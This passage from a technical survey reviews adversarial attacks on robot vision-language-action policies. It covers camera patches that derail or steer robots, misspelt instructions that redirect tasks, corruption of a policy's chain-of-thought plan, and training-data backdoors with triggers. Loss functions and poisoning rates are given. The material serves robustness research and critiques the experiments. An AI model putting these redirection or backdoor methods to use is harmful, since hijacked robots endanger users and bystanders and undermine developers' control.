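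| 40 | 72.4 | 89.7 | 71.7 | 89.1 | 80.7 |

Seeing more than 30 images did not help further on average. The researchers suggest that on short tasks, a longer opening leaves less of the rollout for the patch to affect. The results with so few images are plausible because the table, background and instruction stay much the same throughout. Older attacks did worse under the same restrictions. TMA patches made an average of 33% of rollouts fail with 10 images and 55% with 30.

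Feedback often let the robot recover, but it then took longer to finish the task. The paper's score captures this delay by counting a failure as 1 and a delayed success as the fraction of spare steps it used, where spare steps are those between the normal finishing time and the limit. On the Long suite, patches made from 10 images with the older distance-based attack caused only 12.0% of rollouts to fail, but the score was 73.3%. The successful rollouts must therefore have used about 70% of their spare steps on average.

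That 12.0% is also far below the 46.3% failure rate that the developers of TMA found in earlier tests of OpenVLA on Long without any patch. The researchers may have counted only rollouts that the policy normally completes, or used better-trained copies of the model. Either way, the figures are not directly comparable with those from older papers.

The robot recovered most easily on the Spatial suite, where the movements are short and the policy could correct small deviations before the end. On Long, deviations built up and many rollouts ran out of time. Compounding error may have caused this, but the experiment can't confirm it because the patch stayed in view throughout. On Long, the patch already turned most of the predicted movements by 30 to 60 degrees in the first image where it appeared, which can make a robot fail even if errors don't accumulate.

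The attack also worked on Hume, a policy with a different design, where the average failure rate rose from 60% with 10 images to 84% with 30. On a real ROKAE arm running OpenVLA, a printed patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. These trials also did not test an ordinary printed picture for comparison.

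## Why a fixed attack drifts off its target

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail can accept any wrong movement, so a patch made from the first few images of a rollout can spoil the rest of it. Making the robot put a bowl on a particular plate also requires the hand to be in the right place. Suppose an attacker has 40 commands that would carry the bowl to the plate, and has prepared an alteration of the camera image to force each one. If the hand falls 2 cm behind early on, the later alterations may stop working, because the attacker fitted them to images in which the hand was further along. Even if they still force every remaining command, the arm will release the bowl 2 cm short.

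Even rare misses matter over a long sequence. If each of 40 alterations works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 40 work in only 13% of attempts. At 99%, the figure is 67%. An attacker who can see where the robot has ended up and choose the next command accordingly doesn't need every alteration to work. Some of the earliest targeted attacks on learned policies relied on this kind of feedback.

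### Drift without a target

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail does not need feedback. *DRIFT* (2026) presents a small patch for policies that use flow matching. The attacker computes the patch beforehand with white-box access and gets no feedback during the rollout, yet the paper reports that the patch reliably breaks an off-the-shelf VLA.

*BadWAM* (2026) offers some evidence that such failures build up gradually. It attacks world-action models, which predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. In one example, the robot makes no obviously catastrophic first move, but it later knocks over nearby objects, fails to grasp the second object properly and never finishes the task. Failed rollouts also accumulated much larger changes to the robot's actions than successful ones, which the paper attributes to progressive drift. This is plausible, but failed rollouts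 usually run to the time limit, so their totals may also be larger because they include more steps.

### Planning again after every step

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an "enchanting attack" on agents trained to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning (trial and error to get a high score). The attacker picks a target state, a game screen s*, and tries to make the agent reach it in H steps.

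The attacker first needs to know where a sequence of actions would lead. For this, Lin and colleagues trained a video prediction model M on recordings of the game. Given the current screen s(t) and a list of actions, it predicts the screen at the end:

ŝ(t+H) = M(s(t), a(t), …, a(t+H−1))

A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that brings the predicted screen close to the target, measured by the distance ‖ŝ(t+H) − s*‖. It draws many random sequences, keeps the best fifth, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The attacker then alters the current screen so that the agent takes the first action in the resulting plan.

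After each action, Lin and colleagues make a new plan from the new game screen instead of forcing the next action in the old plan, in case the agent did not take the intended action. If the agent moves left instead of right, the next plan starts from its new position. Replanning therefore corrects for misses, but it requires a new search and a new alteration at every step.

To avoid hand-picking convenient targets, Lin and colleagues saved the game, took H random actions and used the resulting screen as the target. They restored the saved game and ran the attack. They counted an attempt as a success if the final screen was within a set distance of the target. For targets up to about 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games.

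The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, which contain several enemies that move at random. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the randomness making the video prediction model less accurate. Replanning can't fully solve this, because it corrects for what has already happened but still relies on a prediction to choose the next action. Some targets may also have been impossible to reach, because the target screen includes the enemies, which might never return to the same places.

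The 70% figure is hard to interpret. Most of the screen is background, so two screens can be close pixel by pixel even if the player's character is in the wrong place. Lin and colleagues also do not report how often an agent would end up within the set distance without an attack.

In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that the enchanting attack has a low success rate because it is hard to predict and enforce states and actions far into the future. "Low" seems harsh for the three easier games, but 40 steps is short for a robot task, since a LIBERO rollout can last several hundred. Sun and colleagues instead aimed to cause damage. Their attack also uses a prediction model, but it looks only a few steps ahead for a moment when a wrong action would do the most harm. It needed one altered step in a driving simulator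 and two in Pong and Breakout.

Even an attacker who reacts at every step can have trouble steering a robot to a distant goal. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), a second learned policy interfered with the actions of a simulated robot to send it to a different goal. This policy generally succeeded less often when that goal was farther away. It did better when it received only the robot's actions than when it also received the state of the scene, so an attacker may not need a full view to benefit from feedback.

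### Following another policy

An attacker can avoid predicting the future by using a policy of their own. In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) prepared one mask for each action in an Atari game, a fixed pattern that makes the agent take that action when added to any screen. At each step, the attacker's policy picks an action based on the current state of the game, and the attacker adds the matching mask to the agent's view.

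The masks never change, but the attacker chooses which one to apply based on the current state of the game. A surprise such as a random enemy therefore matters much less than in the enchanting attack. The attacker's policy only has to choose the next action from the current screen, without predicting the screen 40 steps later.

Hussenot and colleagues tested this by attacking DQN, an older type of agent, to make it follow Rainbow, a newer type that scores higher. This is a good test of control because a successful attack should raise the agent's score, while merely disrupting the agent would normally lower it. More than 95% of the agent's actions matched Rainbow's choices, and its average score reached Rainbow's level.

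*CopyCAT* (2019) also considered whether the masks would stop working as the game changed. An agent under attack may encounter screens that it rarely or never sees in normal play, so the researchers optimised the masks on 25 games played by the agent and 25 played by the attacker's policy. A revised version of the paper used only screens from the agent's normal play, and the masks still worked on new screens. An alteration fitted to expected scenes can therefore keep its effect outside them, at least in games where much of the screen stays the same.

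In the revised paper, weaker masks matched 85% of the actions, which was not enough for the agent to reach Rainbow's score. It did reach that score with stronger masks, which matched more than 99%. A simpler method that computed a new alteration for every screen matched at most about 75% of actions in Space Invaders and also failed to reproduce Rainbow's behaviour.

At 85%, the agent takes a wrong action about once every seven steps. The attacker's policy can choose the best response to each mistake, but it can't undo a lost life. Feedback probably helps more when a mistake is reversible, such as driving a little too far, than when it isn't, such as dropping the bowl.

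The method does not carry over directly to a robot arm, because it needs a mask for every action. An Atari game has few actions, but OpenVLA's seven action components, with 256 bins each, allow about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

### Steering a robot from a keyboard

Yin, Chai and colleagues avoid this problem in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) by preparing only four patches, one for each direction of movement on a plane. Their attack, TAKO, applies to diffusion policies, which generate movements by refining random noise. A human operator watches the robot and holds down a key to insert the patch for the desired direction into its camera images. When the operator releases the key, the policy receives normal images again and resumes its own task.

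The objective for each patch is simple. For the command "left", the attacker looks for the patch δ that moves the policy's predicted actions as far left as possible, averaged over many images x and over all the actions in a chunk:

maximise the average of σ·a_d(x + δ)

Here a_d is the component of the action along the chosen axis, and σ is +1 or −1, depending on the direction. TMA is designed to make the policy output one exact value, but a TAKO patch only has to push the action in roughly the right direction. The operator can make up for a push that is too weak or too strong.

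Yin and colleagues compared this with a fixed attack that they call target-policy matching. They asked the policy what it would do if its goal were somewhere else, then optimised a patch to produce the same actions while the goal stayed in its normal place:

minimise the average of ‖π(x + δ) − π(x with the goal moved)‖²

Both attacks were tested on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block on a flat surface, flying a simulated delivery drone, driving through a simulated home, and driving a real wheeled robot along a corridor. In each trial, the attacker's target was a place other than the policy's normal goal. Four operators each made ten attempts per task.

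| Task | Policy's own task, no attack | Fixed matching attack | Operator choosing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 10/10 | 0/40 | 40/40 |
| Simulated drone | 10/10 | 0/40 | 40/40 |
| Simulated home | 20/20 | 0/40 | 40/40 |
| Real corridor | 20/20 | 0/40 | 40/40 |

The operators did not need very reliable patches. They reached the target in every trial, even though in a separate test on recorded images, the patches for the simulated home moved the predicted actions in the right direction only about 70% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. (The figures for individual directions in the paper's appendix average 76%.)

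Feedback could make up for such unreliable patches. Suppose the target is ten pushes to the left, and each push goes left 70% of the time and equally far right otherwise. A fixed sequence of 25 "left" commands reaches the target on average, but with a standard deviation of 4.6 pushes, so most attempts miss by several. An operator who watches the robot can keep pressing "left" until it reaches the target, then stop.

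But feedback can't make up for patches that are too weak. Yin and colleagues also tried smaller patches on the block-pushing task. The smallest, which covered about 3% of the image, shifted the policy's actions in the right direction in 79% of images, but the shifts were too small for an operator to steer with. With patches covering 11% of the image, the operator could steer but struggled to complete the task. The operator could do both only with patches covering a quarter of the image, the size used in the main trials.

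### How much of the gap is due to feedback

The difference between 0 and 40 successes does not measure the value of feedback, because the fixed attack had another serious flaw. When Yin and colleagues moved the goal of the block-pushing task and ran the policy without any patch, it failed in all 40 attempts. The policy had learned from demonstrations with a single goal, and its actions were nearly the same wherever the researchers put the new one. The fixed attack copied those actions, so even a patch that reproduced them perfectly would not have reached the attacker's target.

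A second experiment better isolates the effect of feedback. Yin and colleagues tested the same directional patches under two conditions on the block-pushing task. In one, they kept a single patch in place for 150 steps. In the other, an operator watched and switched patches to keep the movement on course. They measured sideways drift, such as how far up or down the agent moved under the command "right".

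Drift grew quickly with the fixed patch but stayed low with the operator. The difference was statistically significant in all four directions (p < 0.02, ten pairs of trials in each). This is good evidence that feedback can keep an attack on target when the patches are the same.

The drift is weaker evidence that a patch loses its effect as the scene changes. The objective for "right" covers only horizontal movement and leaves vertical movement to the policy. The agent could therefore have drifted up or down because the policy was still partly pursuing its own task, even if the patch kept pushing right just as strongly. In one rollout in the paper, the four patches still produced four clearly different movements at five different times, which suggests that they had not lost their effect.

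Runs without any patch would help separate these explanations. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks self-driving policies, uses unattacked drives as a baseline and subtracts their deviation, since they also stray from the reference path. It then requires the remaining deviation to stay high for several steps in a row, because an average over the whole drive can hide a late failure and a high value at a single step can be a brief fluctuation.

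Another useful experiment would be to record an operator's key presses in a successful trial and replay them from a slightly different starting position. The patches, their order and their timing would be the same, so only the feedback would be missing. If the replays usually missed the target, that would be much stronger evidence that feedback matters than a comparison with the matching attack.

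The reworded instructions of Puthumanaillam and colleagues stayed the same throughout each rollout and usually produced the attacker's outcome. Their policy could already do the attacker's task, so it could correct its own course toward the attacker's goal. The policies in the TAKO experiments had no such skill, so the operator had to make the corrections. Yin and colleagues' results don't support their broader claim that matching a target policy is fundamentally incompatible with reaching an attacker's target on a robot.

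### What the operator needs

To use TAKO, an attacker needs the policy's weights to prepare the patches and must then insert them digitally into the live camera images. The attack on the real corridor robot also worked this way, so those trials do not show that a printed patch would work. A printed patch would also be hard to switch several times during a task, and one that fills a quarter of the camera's view would be easy to notice. Someone who can rewrite a robot's camera images may well have simpler ways to control it, such as sending commands to the motors.

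The attacker also has to see what the robot is doing and react in time. The operators were four researchers using a purpose-built interface. The paper does not show how well other people or an automatic controller would do. If the trials were independent, forty successes out of forty would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 91%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the same four people made repeated attempts.

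The tasks were also well suited to this kind of steering. Each involved movement on a plane, which four directions are enough to control, and none required grasping. To put a bowl on a plate, an operator would also have to control height and rotation, and operate the gripper at the right moments. Many mistakes in driving or flying are easy to reverse, but the robot can't retrieve a bowl it has knocked off the table. Yin and colleagues argue that an operator with enough commands is guaranteed to reach the target however the policy drifts, but this holds only if the patches keep working and no mistake is permanent.

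### Using feedback before the attack

An attacker who can't steer the robot live may still be able to use feedback while preparing the attack. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) starts from a problem with existing attacks of this kind, which often use recordings of a robot doing the attacker's task and fit an alteration that makes the policy reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded images. Once the attack begins, the robot may reach states that are not in the recordings, where the recorded actions are no longer right.

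The proposed method, TRACO, runs the policy with the current alteration, observes which states it reaches and works out what the robot should do from there to complete the attacker's task. It then improves the alteration using these new targets and runs the policy again. This resembles DAgger, which trains a policy on the states its own mistakes lead to, except that TRACO corrects the attack instead of the policy.

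This approach should reduce both kinds of error in a fixed attack, since the attacker fits the alteration to images the robot is likely to see and to actions that make sense in those situations. But it covers only states that come up during the practice runs. If someone moves the plate after the attack has begun, an operator at a keyboard can steer the robot toward the new position, while under a fixed alteration the robot can adjust only if the policy itself responds to the change.

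## Redirecting a robot to a different task through its inputs

An attacker who can't control a robot in real time can try to change which task the policy pursues and let the policy choose the movements. This is harder than making the policy repeat one action, because the same input has to produce different commands as the robot reaches, grasps, carries and releases. For example, a robot putting an object on a plate should open its gripper above the plate, but opening it on the way there ruins the task.

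A policy that has already learned to put a bowl on a plate can supply the timing and most of the corrections itself. The attacker only needs an input that affects the policy the same way as the instruction "put the bowl on the plate".

### Changing a few letters

The attack by Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirects a robot by changing a few characters of the instruction before the rollout starts. The altered text can't name the attacker's task or contain phrases that override the command, so the attacker can't simply ask for something else. The attack succeeds only if the attacker's outcome holds at the end and the instructed one does not.

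The search for a suitable wording uses the policy as its own guide. For any camera image, the researchers can query the policy with the original instruction, the attacker's instruction and a candidate wording, then compare the three sets of actions. Let D(attacker) be the distance between the candidate's actions and those under the attacker's instruction, and D(original) the distance to those under the original. The main part of the score is

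loss = max(0, D(attacker) − D(original) + μ)

where μ is a small margin. The loss is zero only if the candidate's actions are closer to the attacker's task by at least μ. The researchers divide both distances by the gap between the two tasks' actions in that image, and they give more weight to images where this gap is large. On the way to the bowl, both instructions may call for nearly the same movement, so those images say little about which task the robot will finish.

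A wording that scores well on recorded images may still fail on the images the robot sees when it runs with that wording. The search therefore starts with images from one normal rollout of each task, runs the robot with the most promising wordings, and adds the resulting images to the set. It includes images from failed attempts because they can show states the robot would have to recover from. This applies the idea behind DAgger to an instruction instead of a policy.

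### How much error the outcome can absorb

Puthumanaillam and colleagues also work out when the attacker's outcome is guaranteed despite small action errors. They start from the bound on the robot's distance from a reference path, which here is the path the policy would follow under the attacker's instruction. The error e(k) is the difference between the policy's actions under the altered wording and under the attacker's instruction, measured in the states the robot reaches under the altered wording.

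Suppose the reference path ends with the bowl well inside the plate, so that any final arrangement within a distance γ of it would also count. Let c be the most by which one unit of change in the robot's state can change the final arrangement. The robot is then certain to reach the attacker's outcome if

c × L × [e(N−1) + α·e(N−2) + … + α^(N−1)·e(0)] ≤ γ

The attack also requires the instructed task to fail, so the left side must be no larger than a second margin, within which no arrangement counts as "the bowl is on the stove". If the stove is far from the plate, the first margin sets the limit.

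Suppose the bowl may land up to 5 cm from its reference position, the policy replans 20 times, and c and L are both 1. If the error is the same at every step, the condition allows 5.7 mm per step when α is 0.9, 2.5 mm when α is 1 and 0.9 mm when α is 1.1. The attack is therefore harder here when errors grow.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack can succeed with larger errors than it allows. Like the bound it comes from, it can also fail to hold when the robot touches an object. The condition is more useful for explaining what a redirection attack requires than for predicting whether one will work, and the researchers confirmed each attack by running it.

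### Results on nine policies

The researchers tested nine policies on LIBERO, including some that use bins, compressed tokens, flow matching and diffusion. In the table, the second column is the share of selected cases in which the policy did the attacker's task when openly asked. The third column is the success rate of the attack, which the researchers tried only where the policy could do both tasks. The last column is an upper limit on the share of all selected cases in which the attack worked, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each LIBERO suite and averaging the results.

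| Policy | Did the attacker's task on request | Attack success where both tasks worked | Attack success in all selected cases, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.7% | 97.5% | 89% |
| GR00T-N1 | 92.6% | 96.8% | 90% |
| π0-FAST | 82.9% | 95.6% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 85.4% | 94.7% | 81% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8% | 93.9% | 89% |
| MolmoAct | 82.1% | 93.4% | 77% |
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 91.8% | 64% |
| Octo | 70.8% | 88.6% | 63% |
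| VLA-0 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 76% |

The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of the nine policies, with an average change of only 3.4 characters. VLA-0 and Octo were the hardest to redirect. VLA-0 writes its actions as text and combines eight predictions into each action it executes. Combining predictions may average out some of the attack's effect, but the experiment does not test this.

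The ranking is different in the last column, where OpenVLA and Octo have the lowest figures, mainly because they often fail at the attacker's task even when asked to do it. A more capable policy gives the attacker more tasks to choose from and carries them out more reliably.

Four of the policies (π0.5, Octo, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1) generate actions from random noise. The researchers checked each attack on these policies with one rollout and a fixed random seed. A wording that works with one sample of noise may fail with another, so attacks on these four could succeed less often in ordinary use.

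### Which parts of the search matter

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested simpler versions of the search on π0.5 and the Goal suite.

| Version of the search | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random small changes that meet the text rules | 11.7% |
| Scoring on a fixed set of images | 54.8% |
| Comparison with the attacker's instruction only | 71.6% |
| No images added from attacked rollouts | 79.3% |
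| Full method | 95.1% |

The baseline of random changes shows that spelling mistakes can occasionally send the robot to the attacker's target, but not nearly often enough to explain the main result. Comparing candidates with both instructions helped a good deal, presumably because some wordings change the robot's behaviour without bringing it closer to the attacker's task.

The contribution of the images from attacked rollouts is less clear. The second and fourth versions both lack these images and use the two instructions for comparison, but their success rates differ by 24.5 points. The fourth may still have tried its candidates in rollouts before choosing one. Adding the images therefore raised the success rate by somewhere between 16 and 40 points. The full method's 95.1% also differs slightly from the 97.9% that the paper reports elsewhere for the same policy and suite.

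The paper reports that its search uses an average of 41.6 policy queries per successful attack, including the initial rollouts, the labelling of their images and the scoring of every candidate. Those steps should take at least several hundred queries. The figure probably leaves something out, so it is not good evidence that the attack needs few queries.

The researchers also tested which part of the instruction causes the effect. They ran π0.5 on an altered instruction but reset its internal activations for the misspelt destination to their values under the correct spelling. The first few actions then no longer resembled the attacker's task. Doing the same for ordinary words such as "put" or "bowl" made little difference. This suggests that the misspelling changes how the policy represents the destination, though the test covered only the first actions from a fixed image. In complete rollouts,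 the actions stayed closer to the attacker's task most of the time, especially where the two tasks required different movements.

### Trials on a real arm

The hardware trials used an SO-100, a tabletop arm with five joints and a gripper, and three policies: π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1. The researchers trained each policy further on 50 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks. They searched for the altered instructions on the robot itself, with a person resetting the scene between attempts. They then ran 15 trials for each task and type of instruction.

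They report that the policies reliably did the original task under the normal instruction but that success at it collapsed under the altered one, and that the attack redirected real robots to the attacker's targets. The researchers moved the objects by up to about 3 cm and turned them by up to about 15 degrees between trials. A wording therefore had to work from several starting arrangements, which made this test harder than the simulation in one respect.

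However, the researchers trained the policies on a single standard phrase for each task, which may have made them unusually sensitive to spelling. Training on many phrasings of each command might make such an attack harder, but the trials did not include a policy trained that way.

The attack's practical importance also depends on whether a person or a filter checks the instruction before the robot receives it. Without such a check, an attacker who can edit the instruction could usually just ask for a different task, so keeping the wording nearly normal would not help. A system that corrects spelling before passing the instruction to the robot would remove many of these changes.

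### Corrupting the reasoning before the action

Some VLAs produce an intermediate plan, often called chain-of-thought reasoning, before they output an action. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses an adversarial patch to change this plan without changing the instruction. The paper tests three policies with different kinds of plan. InstructVLA writes the next subtask in words, MolmoAct outputs tokens for depth and the movement's path, and GraspVLA outputs a box around the target object and a pose for grasping it.

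The attack makes sense only if the plan affects the action, so Huang and colleagues first tested whether it does, without using a patch. In one test, they let the policy produce its plan and then hid the instruction. In another, they replaced the instruction with one for a different task, so the plan might concern an apple while the instruction named a knife. The table gives the share of rollouts in which each task succeeded.

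| Policy | Normal | Instruction hidden | Instruction swapped: task in the plan | Instruction swapped: task in the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | 50.4% | 17.4% | 12.9% | 16.3% |
| GraspVLA | 94.2% | 92.6% | 94.2% | 0% |

GraspVLA followed its plan almost completely, which is unsurprising because a box and a grasping pose already specify which object to pick up and how. MolmoAct showed no clear preference and completed either task in only about 29% of rollouts when the signals conflicted. InstructVLA's movements were also about equally similar to both tasks on average. The paper's general claim that reasoning "strongly governs" action therefore fits GraspVLA well, but for the other two policies the evidence shows only that the plan has some influence.

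To make a patch, Huang and colleagues recorded the policy doing two tasks, such as picking up an orange and picking up a drinks can, with the objects in the same places. They then optimised the patch so that the policy, when told to do one task, would produce the plan and actions it had produced for the other:

L = L(plan) + λ·L(action)

Each term measures the mismatch with the recorded target, and λ sets the weight of the actions. The search needs white-box access. Each patch covered one pair of tasks and 25 arrangements of the objects. The researchers also tested it on ten new arrangements. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task.

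| Attack | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Actions only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Plan only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% |
| Plan and actions (TRAP) | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% |
| TRAP, new arrangements only | 48.0% | 31.6% | 75.2% |

For MolmoAct and GraspVLA, changing the plan alone produced most of the effect. MolmoAct's 48.1% is close to its 50.4% success rate without an attack, although that figure comes from a larger set of tasks. The policy's own ability may limit the attack more than the patch does.

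When the attack targeted only InstructVLA's plan, the policy often wrote the attacker's subtask but then repeated much the same movement instead of carrying it out, so corrupting the plan is not always enough to redirect the robot. The patches for InstructVLA also depended more on the exact wording of the instruction. On the task where the attack worked best, rephrasing the user's request reduced the attack's success rate from 67.4% to 25.1% for InstructVLA, and from 72.0% to 70.6% for MolmoAct.

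Huang and colleagues also tried to make one patch produce the same behaviour under many instructions. When the instructions were unrelated to the scene, such as a request for a box where there was none, the patch worked in 35.7% of cases on MolmoAct, 65.0% on InstructVLA and 21.0% on GraspVLA. When the instructions referred to objects that were present, the rates fell to 0.7%, 25.0% and 6.0%. The patch seems to influence the policy much more when nothing in the scene matches the instruction.

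### From one wrong step to a completed task

In the real-world trials of TRAP, changing one of the robot's decisions was much easier than making it complete the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues told a Franka arm running GraspVLA to pick up a carrot and used a printed patch to try to make it pick up a knife instead. The patch changed the plan for at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only five. The researchers attribute the failures partly to large arm movements, which produced images unlike those used to make the patch. In some cases, the policy also drew its bounding box around the patch instead of the knife.

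In a second setting, the patch served as a tablecloth under the objects. A version optimised pixel by pixel succeeded in 19 of 50 trials, and one designed to look more like an ordinary picture succeeded in 17. The difference is too small to show that the natural appearance weakened the attack. No trials used an ordinary tablecloth, so the results don't show how often the arm would have picked up the knife anyway. In simulation, though, random patches almost never had this effect.

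TRAP uses fixed targets from recordings. TRACO addresses this weakness by computing new targets for the states the attack reaches. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* compared the two approaches on InstructVLA, where TRACO raised TRAP's success rate from 64.0% to 72.8% on familiar arrangements and from 44.0% to 53.6% on new ones.

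The paper also reports attacks on five policies on LIBERO that matched only the policies' actions. With small alterations across the whole image, fixed targets redirected the robot in 46.9% of rollouts and TRACO in 85.2%. With patches, the gain was much smaller, from 46.6% to 53.5%. Redirection therefore does not require attacking a policy's reasoning, even though matching actions alone worked poorly on the three policies in *TRAP*.

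Much of TRACO's gain came from concentrating on the stage where the robot got stuck. If the grasp fails, for example, matching the placing movement more closely doesn't help. The method compares the hand's path with a successful run of the attacker's task and finds the first point where they differ by more than a set distance. It then improves the alteration for the state just before that point, while checking that earlier stages still work. On one flow-matching policy, success was 43.6% with fixed targets, 58.4% with refreshed ones and 89.2% when the method also focused on the point of failure. This focus also reduced the share of optimisation rounds that made the robot lose earlier progress from 21.9% to 7.7%.

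A printed TRACO patch made a real robot arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in eight of 15 trials, compared with four of 15 for the fixed-target attack. With so few trials, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing among existing skills

In all of these experiments, the attacker's task was one the policy could already do. Puthumanaillam and colleagues excluded cases where the policy failed the task when asked to do it directly. TRAP took its targets from the policy's own recordings, and TRACO queries the policy under the attacker's instruction to find out what the robot should do next. The TRACO paper acknowledges that this guidance may be useless if the policy can't recover from its current state. The results are consistent with the attacks selecting an existing skill, but they don't show that an attack can't create a new one, because none of the experiments tried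 to.

Selection is easiest to understand on LIBERO's Goal suite, where the policy learns several tasks in the same scene and needs the instruction to tell them apart. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a policy without instructions. That policy completed only 9.8% of rollouts on Goal, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary policy. It still completed 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, where each scene is paired with a single task.

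This makes the high rates of redirection on the other suites more surprising. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 still completed the original task in 72.8% of rollouts on Long when a generic command such as "do something" replaced every instruction. Yet Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected the same type of policy in 94.9% of the cases they attacked on Long. Both results can be right, since a carefully chosen misspelling may change the policy's behavior even when a vague command does not. But the attack has to overcome the policy's strong tendency to do the usual task in that scene.

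Reports also differ on how often policies can do the attacker's task at all. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025; not the Li of *AttackVLA*) tested policies on 20 tasks that recombine skills from standard LIBERO tasks. π0 succeeded 9% of the time, and no other policy tested exceeded 21%. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report rates of 69% to 95% for their alternative tasks. The figures are not directly comparable because Li deliberately chose tasks that π0 fails, but an independent check of the higher rates would be valuable because the attack depends on them.

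Li's work also offers the best evidence that a policy can do more than instructions alone get it to do. The method extracts a vector from the policy's internal activations for each of two tasks, blends the vectors and writes the result back into the policy as it runs. Blending raised π0's success on the recombined tasks from 9% to 83%. The method requires control of the policy's internal state, so it is not an attack through the camera or the instruction.

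Input attacks can produce movements that are not part of any of the policy's tasks, such as moving the hand in one direction at a constant speed. With TAKO, a human operator could combine such movements to reach a new destination, but the skill came from the operator. None of these studies shows a fixed patch or instruction making a robot complete a manipulation task that the policy could not do when asked. Li's recombined tasks would be suitable for testing whether such an attack is possible, because the policy normally fails them even though it has the necessary skills.

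## Planting a chosen action sequence during training

The attacks on finished policies redirected robots to tasks they could already do. A policy learns its skills from training demonstrations, so someone who can add false ones may be able to teach it new skills. In a backdoor attack, a few demonstrations contain a trigger and show the attacker's task instead of the instructed one.

A backdoored policy can also use feedback to correct the drift that makes a fixed list of commands fail. It has learned the attacker's sequence as it would any other task, by learning which movement should follow each view of the scene. If the hand is short of the plate, the policy can move it further before letting go.

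As in other imitation learning, errors may build up once the robot leaves the intended path, because a handful of poisoned demonstrations covers few positions off it. The policy also has to detect the trigger in each new image, and it may return to the user's task if the arm hides the trigger object.

### The training objective

Let x be an ordinary input (an image and an instruction) and a the demonstrated action. Let x* be an input that contains the trigger and a* the action the attacker wants in that situation. Training on the mixture minimises

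L(θ) = (1 − α) × average of −log p(a | x) + α × average of −log p(a* | x*)

Here θ is the policy's weights, p is the probability it gives to an action, and α is the share of poisoned examples. The first term maintains the policy's performance on its normal tasks, and the second trains it to perform the attacker's task. For policies with continuous actions, a distance measure replaces the logarithm, but the two parts are the same.

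Li and colleagues write the two averages with equal weight. But if the developers simply train on all the data together, each part counts in proportion to its size. An attacker who also controls the training can choose the weights, as Liu and colleagues do in *TrapVLA*.

With α at 4%, a policy that ignored the trigger would still fit 96% of the examples, so the second term has little influence. Li and colleagues found that the backdoor's success rose during training and then fell. They suggest that long training strengthens the policy's reliance on the clean data.

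### Planting a failure or a single action

Failure is the easiest behaviour to plant. *BadVLA* first trains the part of the policy that processes images, so that its output with the trigger is as different as possible from its output without it. It then trains the part that produces actions on clean demonstrations. When the trigger is in view, the action-producing part receives input it never learned to use. Li and colleagues tested this backdoor on three policies, and almost every rollout with the trigger failed. But the attacker can't choose what the robot does instead, because the training objective doesn't include a*. *BadVLA* leaves targeted backdoors to future work.

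In *TabVLA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) planted a single action, opening the gripper, using an attack they later renamed DropVLA. They took demonstrations in which the gripper was holding something, added a trigger and changed only the gripper command. The attack requires access to the training data but not to the model.

In simulated tests, the trigger appeared once the object had left the table, and the attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. With a visual trigger, it succeeded 98.7% of the time even when only 0.31% of the demonstrations were poisoned (one or two out of several hundred). The policy still completed 99.2% of its normal rollouts. A single action is an easy target because the same command works in every scene and the attack ends before errors can build up.

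The attack worked much less well on a real Franka arm, succeeding in 20% of 200 trials. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the visual trigger's position in the image, which changed as the arm moved. In simulation, moving the trigger to the centre of the image reduced the success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%.

*TMT* (2026) illustrates different kinds of backdoor on a task in which the robot should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects. With DropVLA, the arm approaches one of them, but the gripper opens and interrupts the task. With GoBA, which plants a whole task, the robot picks up a "toxic box" and carries it away.

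### BackdoorVLA

Li and colleagues introduced BackdoorVLA in November 2025 to make a robot carry out a long sequence of actions. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, or about two of the 50 for each LIBERO task. Each poisoned demonstration had an object in the scene and a short phrase in the instruction as triggers. They picked the target action sequence for each task at random from the same suite as the task.

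The table gives the percentage of rollouts with both triggers in which the robot carried out the target sequence. The last column is the average success rate on the normal tasks without the triggers.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Normal tasks, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 90.0 | 100 | 92.2 | 19.2 | 75.35 | 87.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 53.3 | 87.8 | 44.4 | 21.0 | 51.63 | 61.0 |
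| π0-FAST | 82.2 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 44.0 | 48.23 | 75.5 |
| Average | 75.2 | 81.5 | 48.9 | 28.07 | 58.4 | 74.7 |

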